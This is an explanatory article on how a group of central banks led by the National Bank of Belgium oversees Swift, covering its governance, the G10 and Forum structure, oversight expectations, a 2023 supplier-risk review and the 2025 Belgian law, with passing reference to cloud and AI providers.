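# Central bank oversight of Swift and its use as a precedent for cloud and AI providers

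## What Swift does and why central banks oversee it

Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between financial institutions. Banks use the messages to instruct one another to make payments, deliver securities and settle currency trades. Swift dates from 1973 and is based in La Hulpe, near Brussels. It takes no deposits, makes no loans and never holds the money its messages refer to. A group of central banks led by the National Bank of Belgium (NBB) has nonetheless overseen it since the late 1990s, because much of the world's finance would stall if the messages stopped.

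### One payment from Belgium to Japan

Suppose a manufacturer in Ghent owes ¥10 million to a parts supplier in Osaka and asks its bank in Brussels to pay. The Brussels bank takes the equivalent in euros out of the manufacturer's account. It cannot put yen into the supplier's account directly because it has no branch in Japan and no access to the Japanese payment system, but it has a yen account at a bank in Tokyo. Bankers call the Tokyo bank the Brussels bank's correspondent. Correspondent banking means keeping accounts at other banks to make payments in places where one does not operate.

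The Brussels bank now sends the Tokyo bank a message over Swift. It contains the amount, the supplier's name, bank and account number, and the account the yen should come from. Swift checks the format, confirms who sent the message and delivers it. The Tokyo bank then subtracts ¥10 million from the Brussels bank's account. If the supplier is also a customer of the Tokyo bank, the bank adds ¥10 million to the supplier's account and the payment is finished. If the supplier banks elsewhere, the Tokyo bank forwards the yen through Japan's domestic payment system.

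Every change of balance in a Swift payment happens on a bank's books. Swift "does not hold funds or manage accounts on behalf of customers", according to its *Position Specification*, a 2025 recruitment document for a board seat. Payment times reflect this division of labour. Half of all payments over Swift reach the recipient's bank within 40 seconds and three quarters within ten minutes, according to the company's press release *Spotlight on Speed* (2026). The recipient may wait much longer. Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025) reports that, on average, 80% of a cross-border payment's journey time comes after the payment has left the network. The causes are local: currency controls, reporting rules, manual processing, and domestic systems that close at night.

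So Swift cannot lose the manufacturer's money the way a failing bank could. But a message may not arrive, or it may be altered, forged by a thief or read by an outsider.

### Size and ownership

Customers sent 11.9 billion messages in 2023 over FIN, Swift's main messaging service, or 47.6 million a day, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024). Swift's *Annual review 2024* reports more than 13.4 billion for 2024, an average of 53.3 million a day, and over 11,500 institutions on the network, in 224 countries and territories. For 2025 Swift reported double-digit growth and a record day of over 68 million messages, but no annual total. If that growth of at least 10% refers to the number of FIN messages, the 2025 total was at least 14.7 billion.

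In 2023, payments like the one to Osaka made up 45% of FIN traffic, securities business 50%, and treasury operations (banks' own dealings in currencies and short-term funds) most of the rest. Europe, the Middle East and Africa generated 62% of messages, the Americas 23% and Asia Pacific 15%. The Singapore FinTech Festival's *Swift*, an exhibitor profile in the company's own words, states that the equivalent of the world's yearly GDP passes over the network roughly every three days. This figure counts the face value of instructions, and a single underlying deal can generate several of them, so it is better evidence of how much business depends on the messages than of how much wealth changes hands.

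Swift is owned by its users, though most of them hold no shares directly. In 2023 the National Bank of Belgium counted 2,335 shareholders among some 11,800 users. Some users without shares have a stake through a parent company, since a subsidiary's payments to Swift can count towards its parent's holding. Each shareholder must hold shares in proportion to what it pays Swift for network services, and Swift recalculates the holdings at least every three years from the previous calendar year's payments. Each share carries one vote and has been worth €10,460 since June 2026. A shareholding bank that sends more traffic therefore has to buy more shares, whether or not it wants the extra influence.

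For most of the time that central banks have overseen Swift, seats on its 25-member board depended on how many shares each country's shareholders held. Shareholders from each of the six countries with the most shares could propose two directors, those from each of the next ten could propose one, and those from the remaining countries could jointly propose up to three. A Belgian law of 2025 required a different structure. In October 2026 Swift announced a Supervisory Board with a chair, four independent directors and ten directors affiliated with shareholders, alongside a management board under the chief executive, as Asset Servicing Times reported in *Swift creates new Supervisory Board*. Swift still allocates shares according to how much shareholders use its services. The reform was partly meant to separate representing shareholders from controlling the company, and Swift planned a separate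 Swift Council to give customers and owners a voice.

Large banks still dominate Swift's board. Eleven of the fifteen people listed in Swift's *Supervisory Board* (2026), which shareholders approved in June, hold posts at banks such as JPMorgan, Citi, HSBC, BNP Paribas and MUFG. The other four are the head of India's retail payments operator, two professional company directors, and a member of the executive board of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The Bundesbank is also one of Swift's overseers.

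User ownership gives Swift a good reason to be reliable, since its owners would be among the first to suffer from an outage. But this safeguard is limited because each bank pays its share of the cost of spare data centres and security staff, yet bears only its own part of the loss if the network fails. The rest falls on other banks, their customers and countries with hardly any shares. Central banks have a reason to care about these wider losses that ownership alone does not give the banks.

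### Why a failure would spread

The supplier in Osaka could probably wait a day for its money, but much of the other traffic on the network has a deadline within hours because it serves financial market infrastructures. These are systems that clear, settle or record payments, securities or derivatives for many institutions at once. More than 235 market infrastructures are connected to Swift.

Banks settle many of their currency trades through CLS, which exchanges both currencies at the same moment so that neither side pays without being paid. CLS works through central banks' payment systems in eighteen currencies, and its members have to pay in on time. Securities trades need similar coordination. A central securities depository, such as Euroclear Bank in Brussels, moves securities from seller to buyer on its books in exchange for payment. A clearing house, or central counterparty, becomes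 the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, and calls for cash from its members when prices move against them. All of these institutions depend on large-value payment systems, such as the euro area's T2, in which banks pay one another in central bank money. The National Bank of Belgium lists all these types of institution among those for which Swift is critical.

If the messages stopped at noon, the Brussels bank could no longer instruct its correspondents or see whether the money it expected that day had come in. Banks fund much of what they pay out from what they receive the same day, so a bank unsure of its receipts would hold back its own payments, and the banks waiting for those payments would then have the same problem. A clearing house that had not received a member's cash by the deadline would have to decide whether the member was insolvent or merely offline. Banks can often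 work around a technical failure at a single bank, but in this case they would all have lost the same channel at the same time.

How much damage a day-long outage would do is a matter of judgement, because it would depend on the hour, the state of the markets and how many urgent payments banks could arrange by other means. Central banks can see the danger without a precise estimate. In a 2024 article in Financial Forum, Nikolaï Boeckx, the NBB's head of Swift oversight, wrote that the central banks set up their joint oversight because of a "significant systemic dependency on Swift".

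A bank that disliked this dependence would have few alternatives. A messaging network's value to each member depends on how many others it can reach, so a bank that moved to a rival could use it to pay only the counterparties that had also moved. Payment Expert's *Does Swift still have the network effect that counts?* (2025) reported that the cross-border payments industry was under more pressure than at any time in the past decade, partly from digital challengers, but also that Swift's traffic had just grown at its fastest pace in 15 years. This growth does not prove that banks could not leave, but it suggests that competition has not yet made Swift less necessary.

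### Between banking law and infrastructure law

Public authorities have two long-established ways of dealing with institutions whose failure would hurt others. In supervision, an authority has legal power to give orders to a licensed institution, such as a bank, and to punish it. In oversight, a central bank monitors payment and settlement arrangements for safety and efficiency, traditionally without licensing them or issuing binding orders.

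Supervision and oversight differ in what they examine as well as in their force. The National Bank of Belgium, in *The Bank's role in oversight and prudential supervision of financial market infrastructures* (2024), explains that supervisors examine whether a firm is financially sound, while overseers examine whether a system works safely for everyone who uses it. Euroclear Bank is subject to both because it is a bank that also runs a settlement system. Its supervisors assess its finances against banking law. Its overseers apply the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures (PFMI), global standards from 2012, and examine risks such as whether a participant's bankruptcy could unwind trades that other participants regard as complete.

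Neither banking rules nor infrastructure law fits Swift. Banking rules exist largely because banks fund long-term loans with short-term deposits, which leaves them exposed if depositors want their money back at once. Swift has no depositors and no loan book, so a rule on how much capital to hold against bad loans would have nothing to apply to. Infrastructure law applies to systems that clear, settle or record transactions. Swift does none of these, but delivers the instructions on which such systems act. The National Bank of Belgium's statutory task is to oversee payment, clearing and settlement systems, and it says it includes Swift because many of those systems use it.

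A company in Swift's position is called a critical service provider, meaning that financial market infrastructures need its services to operate, though it is not an infrastructure itself. An annex to the PFMI sets out expectations for such providers, but it is a standard rather than a law. For most of the period since the late 1990s, central banks relied mainly on moral suasion to influence Swift, using argument, reputation and standing relationships without legal compulsion.

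Other parts of the financial system had meanwhile moved towards binding rules. The EU wrote the international standards for clearing houses into law in 2012 and those for securities depositories in 2014, and Belgium legislated for the large processors of card payments in 2017. Swift became subject to binding rules only with the law of 2025.

Swift's owners elect its board, and the board and management run the company. Swift loosely describes itself on its website as "governed by the world's central banks". In a fuller account, it explains more carefully that central bank oversight gives it no certification, approval or authorisation, and that it remains responsible for the security and reliability of its own systems.

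The line between carrying messages and running a payment arrangement may also shift. In 2025 Swift announced a blockchain-based ledger, a shared record of transactions that it plans to use first for round-the-clock cross-border payments. It is also developing a payment scheme, a set of common rules on fees and speed for banks that send money abroad for consumers and small businesses. The NBB already oversees card payment schemes. If Swift's new services grow, the statement that it is neither a bank nor an infrastructure may need further qualification. In Goret and de Guzman's *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (2025), NBB analyst Vincent Versluys lists the expansion of Swift's services into competitive markets among the reasons for giving its oversight a firmer legal basis.

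For more than two decades, banks worldwide depended on one private company in Belgium that the usual financial laws did not cover, and central banks from several countries oversaw it jointly by agreement. Can authorities in many countries oversee a single provider when each has its own interests and only one has the company on its territory? And would the method work for other providers? Banks now rely heavily on outside technology companies. The National Bank of Belgium calls cloud services "a prime example" of this, and banks may come to rely on the companies that develop AI models in a similar way.

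## Who oversees Swift and how information passes between them

Twelve central banks decide together how to oversee Swift. They are the central banks of Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Central Bank (ECB). The eleven countries make up the Group of Ten (G10), which kept its name when Switzerland became the eleventh member. Fifteen other central banks, including those of China, India and Brazil, discuss the oversight with the twelve but do not take part in the decisions.

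### How the arrangement developed

The National Bank of Belgium says the G10 central banks formalised the arrangement in 1997, while Swift says its oversight began in 1998. The central banks probably reached their agreement in 1997 and started work under it in 1998, though neither organisation states this.

The central banks reviewed the arrangement in 2004 and 2005. *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006), a short public statement by the National Bank of Belgium (NBB), explains that because Swift's business was international, the G10 central banks concluded that a joint Oversight Group led by the NBB would best serve their common interest in financial stability. The NBB also states that the group monitors Swift's activities only where they affect financial stability. Much of what Swift does, including some of its most controversial decisions, is therefore outside the arrangement.

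Central banks were writing general rules for this kind of cooperation at about the same time. The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems' *Central bank oversight of payment and settlement systems* (2005), by a group of central bank experts, set out ten principles. Five apply to oversight in general and five only to oversight that several central banks share. The committee took most of them from its own earlier work and that of earlier groups that reported to the G10 governors. Swift's overseers therefore came from institutions that had spent years working out how to share oversight, and were not inventing a method for one company.

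In 2012 the G10 central banks added the Swift Oversight Forum, through which they share information with a larger group. Swift describes this as the last review of the arrangement, but the NBB wrote in 2024 that the last major review was in 2005. They seem to disagree about what counts as major, since the Forum widened information sharing but left decisions with the same central banks. The NBB was also arguing in 2024 that the framework needed a legal basis, and cited the banking and cybersecurity rules that had appeared since 2005.

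### Why the NBB leads

The National Bank of Belgium (NBB) leads the oversight because Swift has its seat in Belgium. Economic weight does not explain the choice, since Belgium accounts for less than 3% of the EU economy, according to the IMF's *Belgium Encouraged to Continue Strengthening Oversight of Critical Payments Node* (2018). The NBB's lead role is permanent and does not rotate among the G10.

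Central banks commonly give the lead to the authority in the provider's home country. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Payments System Board Annual Report* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for CLS, a currency settlement system with a US charter. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York coordinates the central banks' oversight, and Australia's central bank takes part because CLS settles trades in Australian dollars. But the Federal Reserve also has legal powers over CLS as its regulator and supervisor, whereas the NBB had no comparable powers over Swift until the law of 2025.

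Under Responsibility E of the PFMI, the global standards for infrastructures, central banks, market regulators and other authorities should cooperate both within and across borders. At least one authority should organise the cooperation, and for an international system, the home country's authority is presumed to do so if no other does. Cooperating does not change any authority's legal powers, so the Bank of England gives up no power over British payment systems by working with the NBB on Swift. Responsibility E concerns infrastructures, which Swift is not, and it dates from 2012, about fifteen years after the G10 agreement. It is better read as a description of good practice that the Swift arrangement already followed than as the source of the NBB's role.

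The NBB's location also has practical advantages. Its staff can meet Swift's managers at short notice, and because Belgian company law governs Swift, any legal duty on how the company organises its board has to come from Belgium. In 2018 the IMF recommended stronger powers for the NBB, partly to protect Belgium's reputation as a centre for financial infrastructure. Protecting that reputation is a motive for strict oversight, but perhaps also for keeping embarrassing findings quiet. The presence of the other central banks provides some protection against that risk.

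### The four groups

The NBB has a dedicated team that follows Swift daily. It also chairs the international meetings, provides the secretariat and checks whether decisions are carried out. The central banks do the rest of their work in four groups, and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Basel that serves central banks, is also represented.

Specialists from the G10 central banks form the Technical Group, which examines Swift's operations, cybersecurity and three lines of defence. The three lines are the staff who run a service and manage its risks, the separate risk and security teams who check them, and the internal auditors who check both. The Technical Group reports directly to senior officials in the Oversight Group. The Technical Group can judge whether Swift's controls are good enough, but it does not set policy.

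The Oversight Group is the decision-making body, where senior officials of the G10 central banks set the overseers' strategy, choose what to examine, agree on conclusions and make recommendations to Swift. For most of the arrangement's history, the group could recommend changes at Swift but not order them.

The Reserve Bank of Australia reports that the Oversight Group decided to give Swift oversight a basis in law. The group had to agree on the content before the proposal went to the Belgian Parliament, which adopted the law in April 2025. Foreign central banks therefore helped shape the law but needed Belgian legislators to pass it.

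The overseers deliver recommendations to Swift through the Executive Group, where their representatives meet the company's leadership. In 2023, the National Bank of Belgium described Swift's board and entire executive management as standing participants. The overseers can therefore speak directly to the people who can approve spending on a repair, rather than through a compliance department. Swift replaced its single board with two in October 2026, so a recommendation about a data centre, for example, now concerns both the Management Board, which would carry it out, and the Supervisory Board, which monitors the managers.

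The Oversight Forum brings the twelve together with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the central banks of Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and Turkey. Members discuss the overseers' conclusions, plans and priorities, and the security programme that Swift runs for its customers. They can also question Swift's board and senior managers on selected topics. The Forum met online during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the NBB planned to return to in-person meetings in 2024.

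Forum seats are allocated according to a country's share of Swift's traffic and the membership of the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, which succeeded the committee that wrote the 2005 principles. The NBB's annual reports give no minimum share of traffic or application procedure. The Forum's membership closely follows that of the G20, the group of major economies, and all nineteen countries that are individual G20 members have a central bank in the Forum.

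The G20 central banks take part in the oversight discussions but not in the decisions, although the NBB writes that they are "directly involved" in the oversight. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) describes its membership as a chance to discuss oversight and give input on the Oversight Group's priorities and policies. Australia's high-value payment system depends on Swift, as does CLS, which settles Australian dollar trades. The RBA can ask the Oversight Group to look into a risk to either, but the group can decide that something else is more urgent.

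### The memoranda and the Protocol

The arrangements for overseeing Swift rely on memoranda of understanding, not a treaty. Such memoranda are written agreements on cooperation that the parties do not intend to be enforceable in court. The National Bank of Belgium (NBB) has one with Swift and a separate one with each of the other G10 central banks, including the ECB. That makes twelve memoranda if the Federal Reserve counts as one institution.

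The NBB is a party to all the agreements, so the Bank of Japan, for example, can take part without signing one with Swift or the Bank of England. If each of the thirteen organisations had signed an agreement with every other, they would have needed 78. Separate agreements make it easier to allow for differences between countries' secrecy laws, though a single agreement signed by all thirteen would have been simpler.

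According to Swift, the company and the NBB have also signed a Swift Oversight Protocol, which sets out their common understanding of what the oversight is for and which activities serve that purpose. Under the Protocol, which they revise from time to time, information reaches the other overseers through the NBB. The NBB mentions both a memorandum with Swift and the Protocol in the same report without explaining how they relate, and they may be the same document.

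This kind of arrangement is easy to adapt, and the central banks could create the Forum in 2012 without any parliament's approval. But for more than 25 years, a central bank that thought Swift was withholding a document could not have gone to court on the basis of the memoranda. The 2025 law keeps the cooperative structure and the NBB's lead but gives the NBB stronger powers to obtain information, as the NBB's Vincent Versluys explains in his part of the article by Goret and de Guzman.

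### From Swift to the overseers and back

During Europe's 2022 energy crisis, some countries drew up plans for electricity shutdowns. The overseers reviewed the equipment that would keep Swift's control centres and data centres running through a power cut, including backup generators and their fuel supplies. The NBB does not publish the papers from such reviews, but a concern about fuel would be passed on roughly as follows.

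The documents that overseers typically receive include Swift's board papers, security audit reports, incident reports and later reviews of those incidents. If a board paper mentioned that a data centre had fuel for only a few days, for example, the NBB's team could ask Swift's managers how quickly they could get more. If the answer depended on a supply contract that the team had never seen, Swift would be supposed to help find the relevant internal documents. This help is useful because outsiders rarely know what to ask for, but it also means that the overseers partly depend on Swift to point them to evidence against it.

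The NBB then passes the matter to the Technical Group, whose specialists compare Swift's preparations with the expectation of reliability, one of the overseers' five High-Level Expectations for Swift. They might conclude that a few days' fuel is enough because a second data centre could take over. If they are not satisfied, they take the problem to the Oversight Group, which can recommend a larger reserve or a second supplier. The Executive Group puts the recommendation to Swift's leadership, and the NBB tracks the response. Swift remains responsible for its own systems, even if the generators fail after the overseers have approved its preparations.

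Information can also reach the overseers faster than through this sequence of meetings. During 2022 they watched Swift's operations more closely than usual and received weekly updates until the end of the year.

The NBB's central position gives it some power over what the other central banks know. If its team overlooks a problem in a board paper, the Technical Group may never discuss it. But the other central banks see some of the evidence for themselves. In 2023 the Oversight Group decided on an on-site review of how Swift manages its suppliers, and representatives of other central banks supported the week-long visit. They examined documents from Swift beforehand and interviewed staff from several departments, at headquarters or by video.

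### Who does not receive the information

Both the Protocol and the memoranda between central banks have rules on keeping non-public information confidential, because a security audit of Swift would help anyone planning to attack it. Swift says the confidentiality terms cover "each of the other cooperating central banks", which may include the Forum's members as well as the G10. The full texts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which papers go to the Forum. The Forum's published tasks suggest that members learn the overseers' conclusions and discuss chosen topics, while the detailed technical work stays with the G10.

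The arrangement has no separate group for bank supervisors. In Belgium, the NBB both oversees Swift and supervises banks, but Canada, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland have supervisory authorities separate from their central banks. The published terms do not entitle those authorities to Swift's board papers or audit reports.

Swift's customers have to declare each year how far they comply with its security rules, and Swift lets supervisors see the declarations of the banks they supervise. The overseers encouraged this from the start, because a supervisor could use the declarations to decide which banks to inspect first. But some countries have several supervisory authorities, and Swift had trouble identifying the right ones and connecting them to the system. The NBB wrote in both its 2023 and 2024 reports that supervisors' use of the data had fallen short of expectations.

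The overseers know a great deal about Swift but have only summary figures about its thousands of customers, while a supervisor knows its own banks but not the network that connects them. So neither has a full view of an attack that involves both, such as the one in 2016, when thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent forged Swift messages.

The IMF also found the sharing of information too limited when it examined Swift's oversight in 2017, as part of its five-yearly assessment of Belgium's financial sector. The Belgian Financial Forum's *FSAP* (2018) reprints the IMF's summary, which recommends that the authorities improve the NBB's ability to share information with foreign authorities. The summary does not specify which foreign authorities or what information. Central banks outside the arrangement can read the NBB's public annual report, but the NBB says the report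 covers only a selection of topics from the overseers' work.

### Consensus and the single entry point

The overseers try to reach consensus in both the Technical Group and the Oversight Group, and they decided to keep this practice when they revised the framework. Without consensus, Swift could receive conflicting instructions from its twelve overseers. For example, one central bank might want it to keep more data in Europe, while another might want a further data centre in Asia. Swift could also use a public disagreement between its overseers as an excuse for doing nothing. Consensus is especially important because the overseers rely mainly on persuasion, and a recommendation from twelve central banks is harder to ignore than the view of one.

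Having one entry point saves work for both sides. Swift can explain an incident once, to the NBB, and the smaller central banks do not each need a full team of Swift specialists. Fewer copies of sensitive documents should also mean fewer leaks, although the other overseers still need to see the documents to form an informed view.

Because the overseers decide by consensus, the most reluctant member can delay or weaken a decision. Their minutes are not public, so it is hard to know how often this happens. In March 2018 the IMF recommended that Belgium consider adding legal powers to its use of persuasion, and the Belgian Parliament passed the law seven years later. This long delay does not by itself show that consensus was to blame. The overseers may have spent part of that time trying other improvements, and the IMF noted in August 2018 that the NBB had already taken steps to strengthen its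 oversight.

Overall, the IMF judged that the arrangement "has proven effective" but faced new risks, above all cyberattacks on Swift's users. This is the most relevant outside assessment, since the IMF's experts interviewed both the authorities and market participants. It is still limited evidence that shared oversight works, because Swift's owners have their own strong reasons to keep the network running and could be as responsible for its good record as the central banks.

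### Countries without a seat

Swift connects institutions in 224 countries and territories, and 27 central banks help oversee it. Even if the ECB is counted as representing every euro-area country, around 180 countries and territories have no representation. Many are very small, but they include Bangladesh, Nigeria and Pakistan. The South African Reserve Bank is the only African central bank in the Forum.

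Nine of the inner circle's twelve members are European, and six of those nine belong to the euro area's system of central banks. Sweden helps decide what the overseers recommend, while China and India can only comment. Membership reflects which countries were rich enough to lend to the IMF in the early 1960s rather than the size of their economies today.

This arrangement is partly justified by message traffic. Europe, the Middle East and Africa send about four times as many messages as Asia Pacific, and much of the risk to the financial system lies where the traffic is. But a country can depend heavily on Swift even if its share of the traffic is small. A small economy may send few messages and still need them to pay for food and fuel imports. If the network failed, its banks might have fewer other ways to reach foreign correspondents than a large bank in Frankfurt or New York.

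The Forum is the overseers' main answer to this complaint. In 2018 the IMF recommended adding countries from more regions and at various stages of development, and reported that the NBB had already invited several more. The Forum had 20 central banks at the time, according to the IMF. Swift's website now lists 27, so the invitations probably had some effect. But they did not bring in any of the poorest countries, and no Forum member gained a vote in the Oversight Group.

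The list may be out of date. In August 2026 it still included the Bank of Russia, more than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it also gave Saudi Arabia's central bank a name that the bank had dropped in 2020. The Bank of Russia's inclusion is therefore weak evidence that Russian officials still attend.

Expanding the Oversight Group from twelve central banks to 27 would make consensus harder to reach, and governments in open conflict with one another might not want to share details of Swift's defences. These are good reasons to keep technical papers within a small group, but weaker reasons to keep the same twelve members permanently, since a few seats could rotate among regions without making the group much larger.

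Countries without a seat among the overseers have one other way to influence Swift, through their commercial banks. Swift's shareholders in each country form a National Member Group, which advises the company and proposes candidates for its board. But Swift allocated board seats by message traffic until the recent reform, so countries that sent few messages had little influence on the board either.

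## What the overseers expect of Swift and how they press for it

In 2007, about a decade after agreeing to oversee Swift together, the G10 central banks set out in writing five High-Level Expectations for it, covering risk management, information security, reliability and resilience, technology planning, and communication with users. The published wording is general and sets no minimum number of data centres or maximum length for an outage, so Swift has to explain its own arrangements and the overseers have to judge whether they are good enough.

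### The five expectations in practice

The most detailed public guide to what a company has to show is a list of 56 questions in *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2013), a consultation draft by the central banks' payments committee and the international organisation of securities regulators (CPSS-IOSCO). The questions are for critical service providers in general, but they are grouped under the same five headings as the expectations for Swift.

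Under risk management, Swift has to identify the risks to its critical services and show that it deals with them. If it depended on one small supplier for security software, for example, it should have a record of that dependence, an estimate of what would happen if the supplier failed, and a decision to find a second supplier or accept the risk. Internal auditors, who must be independent of the managers concerned, check the process and report to the board. Much of this tests how Swift makes decisions, so the auditors could be satisfied that Swift had taken a risk knowingly, while the overseers could still worry about the risk and object to the decision.

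Information security means keeping messages secret, unaltered and available. One test is how Swift controls administrator accounts, since someone with wide access to its systems could do more damage than most outsiders. Swift has to show who approves such access, how often it checks whether people still need it, and how it removes access when they leave. Written policies are weak evidence of whether an intruder could get in, so in 2023 the overseers also planned to examine the results of threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers.

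For reliability and resilience, the overseers expect Swift's data centres to have different risk profiles, so that one flood or power failure does not disable them all. The backup must have the capacity to carry the critical services for a sustained period. After an incident, Swift has to find the root cause and show what it has done to prevent a repeat.

Technology planning covers the whole life of a system, from choosing a standard to retiring it. The largest recent example is the move to ISO 20022, a message format that holds more structured data about a payment than Swift's older one. Banks began using it for cross-border payments in March 2023, and Swift planned to support both formats until November 2025. Swift also built a translation service so that a bank could receive messages in both. An error in that service could have affected payments at thousands of banks at once. Before the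 launch, the overseers examined the project plan, the risk assessment, and the scope and testing of the translation service, according to the National Bank of Belgium.

The overseers expect Swift to communicate with its users because users also have to protect themselves. When security researchers discovered a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into much of the world's software, Swift told its users what it knew and what they should do. The overseers review whether such warnings are complete and arrive in time.

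The NBB's Nikolaï Boeckx wrote in Financial Forum that these headings give both sides "a common language" but that the overseers can raise other topics with management and internal audit. However, Swift states on its website that the overseers seek assurance about risks only to the extent that Swift controls them. A bank's badly protected computer is therefore mainly the bank's problem, although Swift's Customer Security Programme, created after the Bangladesh Bank theft, has made the boundary less clear.

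### From one company's expectations to a general standard

Annex F of the 2012 Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures (PFMI) contains five expectations for critical service providers. Their headings match those of the expectations the overseers had given Swift in 2007. Swift notes in *CPSS-IOSCO’S Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures (FMIs)* that the two lists cover the same aspects, and the NBB now treats them as one. Given the dates and the matching headings, the drafters very likely generalised the Swift list, though this evidence is circumstantial.

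Annex F gives authorities two ways to check a provider, because Swift's relationship with its overseers was unusual and a general standard also had to work for companies that had no such relationship. An authority can deal with the provider directly, as the NBB does with Swift, or it can tell the infrastructure that uses the provider what it expects, and the infrastructure then has to obtain assurances from the provider. In both cases the infrastructure remains responsible for its own operations. The ECB takes the same position for the euro area, where each payment or settlement system has to make sure its critical service providers meet the standards.

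Annex F covers only the services that infrastructures need to operate. It excludes a provider's other business and, unless an authority decides otherwise, ordinary utilities such as water, electricity and basic telecommunications.

The Clearing House, a bank-owned US company that runs payment systems, opposed the plan to assess providers against Annex F. Its *TCH Opposes CPSS-IOSCO Method for Assessment of FMI Servicers* (2014) summarises the company's comment letter. The company argued that US regulators had no authority to enforce the standards on providers and that infrastructures lacked the market power to do so. If both points were right, neither route to enforcement would work. The company also called the method too rigid and argued that infrastructures already monitored their critical providers' performance.

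The international committees went ahead and announced the final assessment method in December 2014 (CPMI-IOSCO, *Principles for financial market infrastructures*, 2014). The central banks' committee had by then changed its name from CPSS to CPMI. But the objection about legal authority was partly correct, because Annex F has only as much force as national law gives it. It has some force in the United Kingdom, where providers to payment systems "have regard to" it if they are specified under an Act of Parliament (Bank of England, 2018). Swift's overseers had no equivalent law to rely on.

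### How the overseers gather evidence

Swift says it has given its overseers an annual self-assessment against the High-Level Expectations since 2007. The 2013 draft for Annex F similarly assumed that the provider would typically carry out or commission the assessment and then hand it over.

An external security auditor also reports on Swift's policies, procedures and controls under the same five headings. Its reports follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than auditing past accounts. The overseers review the reports thoroughly every year and challenge them. This scrutiny is needed because a company's auditor tests the controls that the company describes, and the description may omit an important one.

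The overseers choose their other work according to risk. They use each year's assessment to plan the next year's work, and after each quarter they decide which subjects need a deeper review or more information from Swift. They then ask for documents and hold meetings. The meetings with Swift's internal auditors are probably among the most useful, since they have already spent months looking for faults inside the company.

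How closely the overseers follow Swift's board is less clear. In 2023 the National Bank of Belgium reported that Swift's leaders attended meetings of the overseers' Executive Group. A year later it described the group's role as including "attendance of Swift board and executive management meetings". This could mean that overseers sit in on Swift's own board meetings, or it could be a clumsy description of the same arrangement. Overseers who sat in could hear directors argue about the cost of a repair before deciding, instead of hearing only the decision afterwards.

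Overseers can also visit Swift's offices and operating sites. A visit lets them see whether staff follow the written procedures and how seriously the company takes security, which is hard to judge from documents.

If the overseers find a problem, a question from the NBB's team may be enough to get Swift to fix it. If not, they can take it through the groups to a formal recommendation, and they can put it back on the agenda the next year if the fix is unfinished. Before the 2025 law, if Swift ignored a recommendation, the overseers could only talk to it again, perhaps with more senior people.

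### The 2023 review of Swift's suppliers

The best-documented use of these tools is the 2023 on-site review of how Swift manages risks from its suppliers (third-party risk management).

The National Bank of Belgium gives several reasons why the overseers chose this topic. An attacker who cannot break into a well-defended company directly may get in through one of its suppliers, for example by hiding malicious code in a software update that the company then installs. Relying heavily on start-ups is also risky because their security practices and business models are unproven. The Covid-19 pandemic had increased the financial sector's dependence on outside technology, including cloud services, and the EU had just written rules on supplier risk into DORA, its law on digital resilience in finance.

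The overseers also had a practical reason, as Swift was already updating how it managed suppliers and they wanted to know what it did at the time and what it planned to change. They were particularly interested in how it sorted suppliers into categories, managed them from selection to the end of the contract, reduced the risks they posed, and kept its services running if one of them failed.

Before the week of interviews, the review team studied outside guidelines on supplier risk and Swift's own policies so that it could compare the company's answers with them. The team had to question several departments because many parts of a company deal with suppliers. The NBB does not name the other central banks that took part or give the size of the team.

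The team then wrote observations on what Swift could improve. The Oversight Group approved the report and sent it to Swift, and the Technical Group was to monitor the company's response during 2024. Swift had by then defined new processes for monitoring suppliers, based on recently published good practice, and was gradually moving its existing critical suppliers to them. The overseers made this transition a focus of their work for the year.

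The NBB published much less about the review's outcome than about its procedure. It wrote that the review produced "a few observations" that required action, but did not say what they were, how serious they were or when Swift had to deal with them. Swift had also started to change its processes before the visit, so even a complete list of later improvements would not show which ones the review caused. The review is therefore good evidence that the overseers can get inside the company and question its staff, but weak evidence that they can make it do something it would not otherwise have done.

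### What the overseers examined next

For 2024 the overseers planned to spend much of their time on cybersecurity and on how Swift develops and changes its software. Swift was adopting faster development methods and releasing new products in a more competitive market, and the overseers wanted assurance that its network would remain at least as resilient as before. Their topics for 2023 had included Swift's longer-term plans for quantum cryptography, which uses quantum physics to protect data.

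The overseers also planned to work on how Swift reports incidents, because of what the National Bank of Belgium (NBB) called a "slight uptick in service availability-related issues". The NBB has rarely published signs of trouble at Swift itself, and it did not give the number, duration or causes of these issues.

By 2025 the NBB was focusing more on Swift's choice of technology and its governance. In the article by Goret and de Guzman on the NBB's 2025 report, Vincent Versluys named Swift's growing use of new and off-the-shelf technologies as one reason for changing the oversight, along with geopolitical and regulatory changes. Off-the-shelf products make the 2023 review more relevant because each one brings in an outside supplier. The five expectations still guided the work, but the Belgian law of 2025 added subjects they had not spelled out, such as directors' independence and conflicts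 of interest, which made the structure of the board a matter for the overseers as well as the owners.

### Why a company would comply without an order

Until the Belgian law, Swift could reject a recommendation without risking a fine. The NBB's accounts of 2022 and 2023 nonetheless describe Swift supplying documents, opening its offices and promising improvements. Several explanations for this cooperation are plausible, but some have much stronger public evidence than others.

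Nobody could order Swift to follow the expectations in Annex F, but its customers gave it the best-documented reason to do so. Many of them are infrastructures that have to satisfy their own regulators, and under the PFMI they are responsible for the risks their providers create. Some of the most important were therefore under legal pressure to use a provider that met the expectations. If Swift refused to meet them, a clearing house that used it would have to explain to its regulator why it relied on Swift. In its own paper on the PFMI, Swift presents its assurance to customers as a way of helping them comply.

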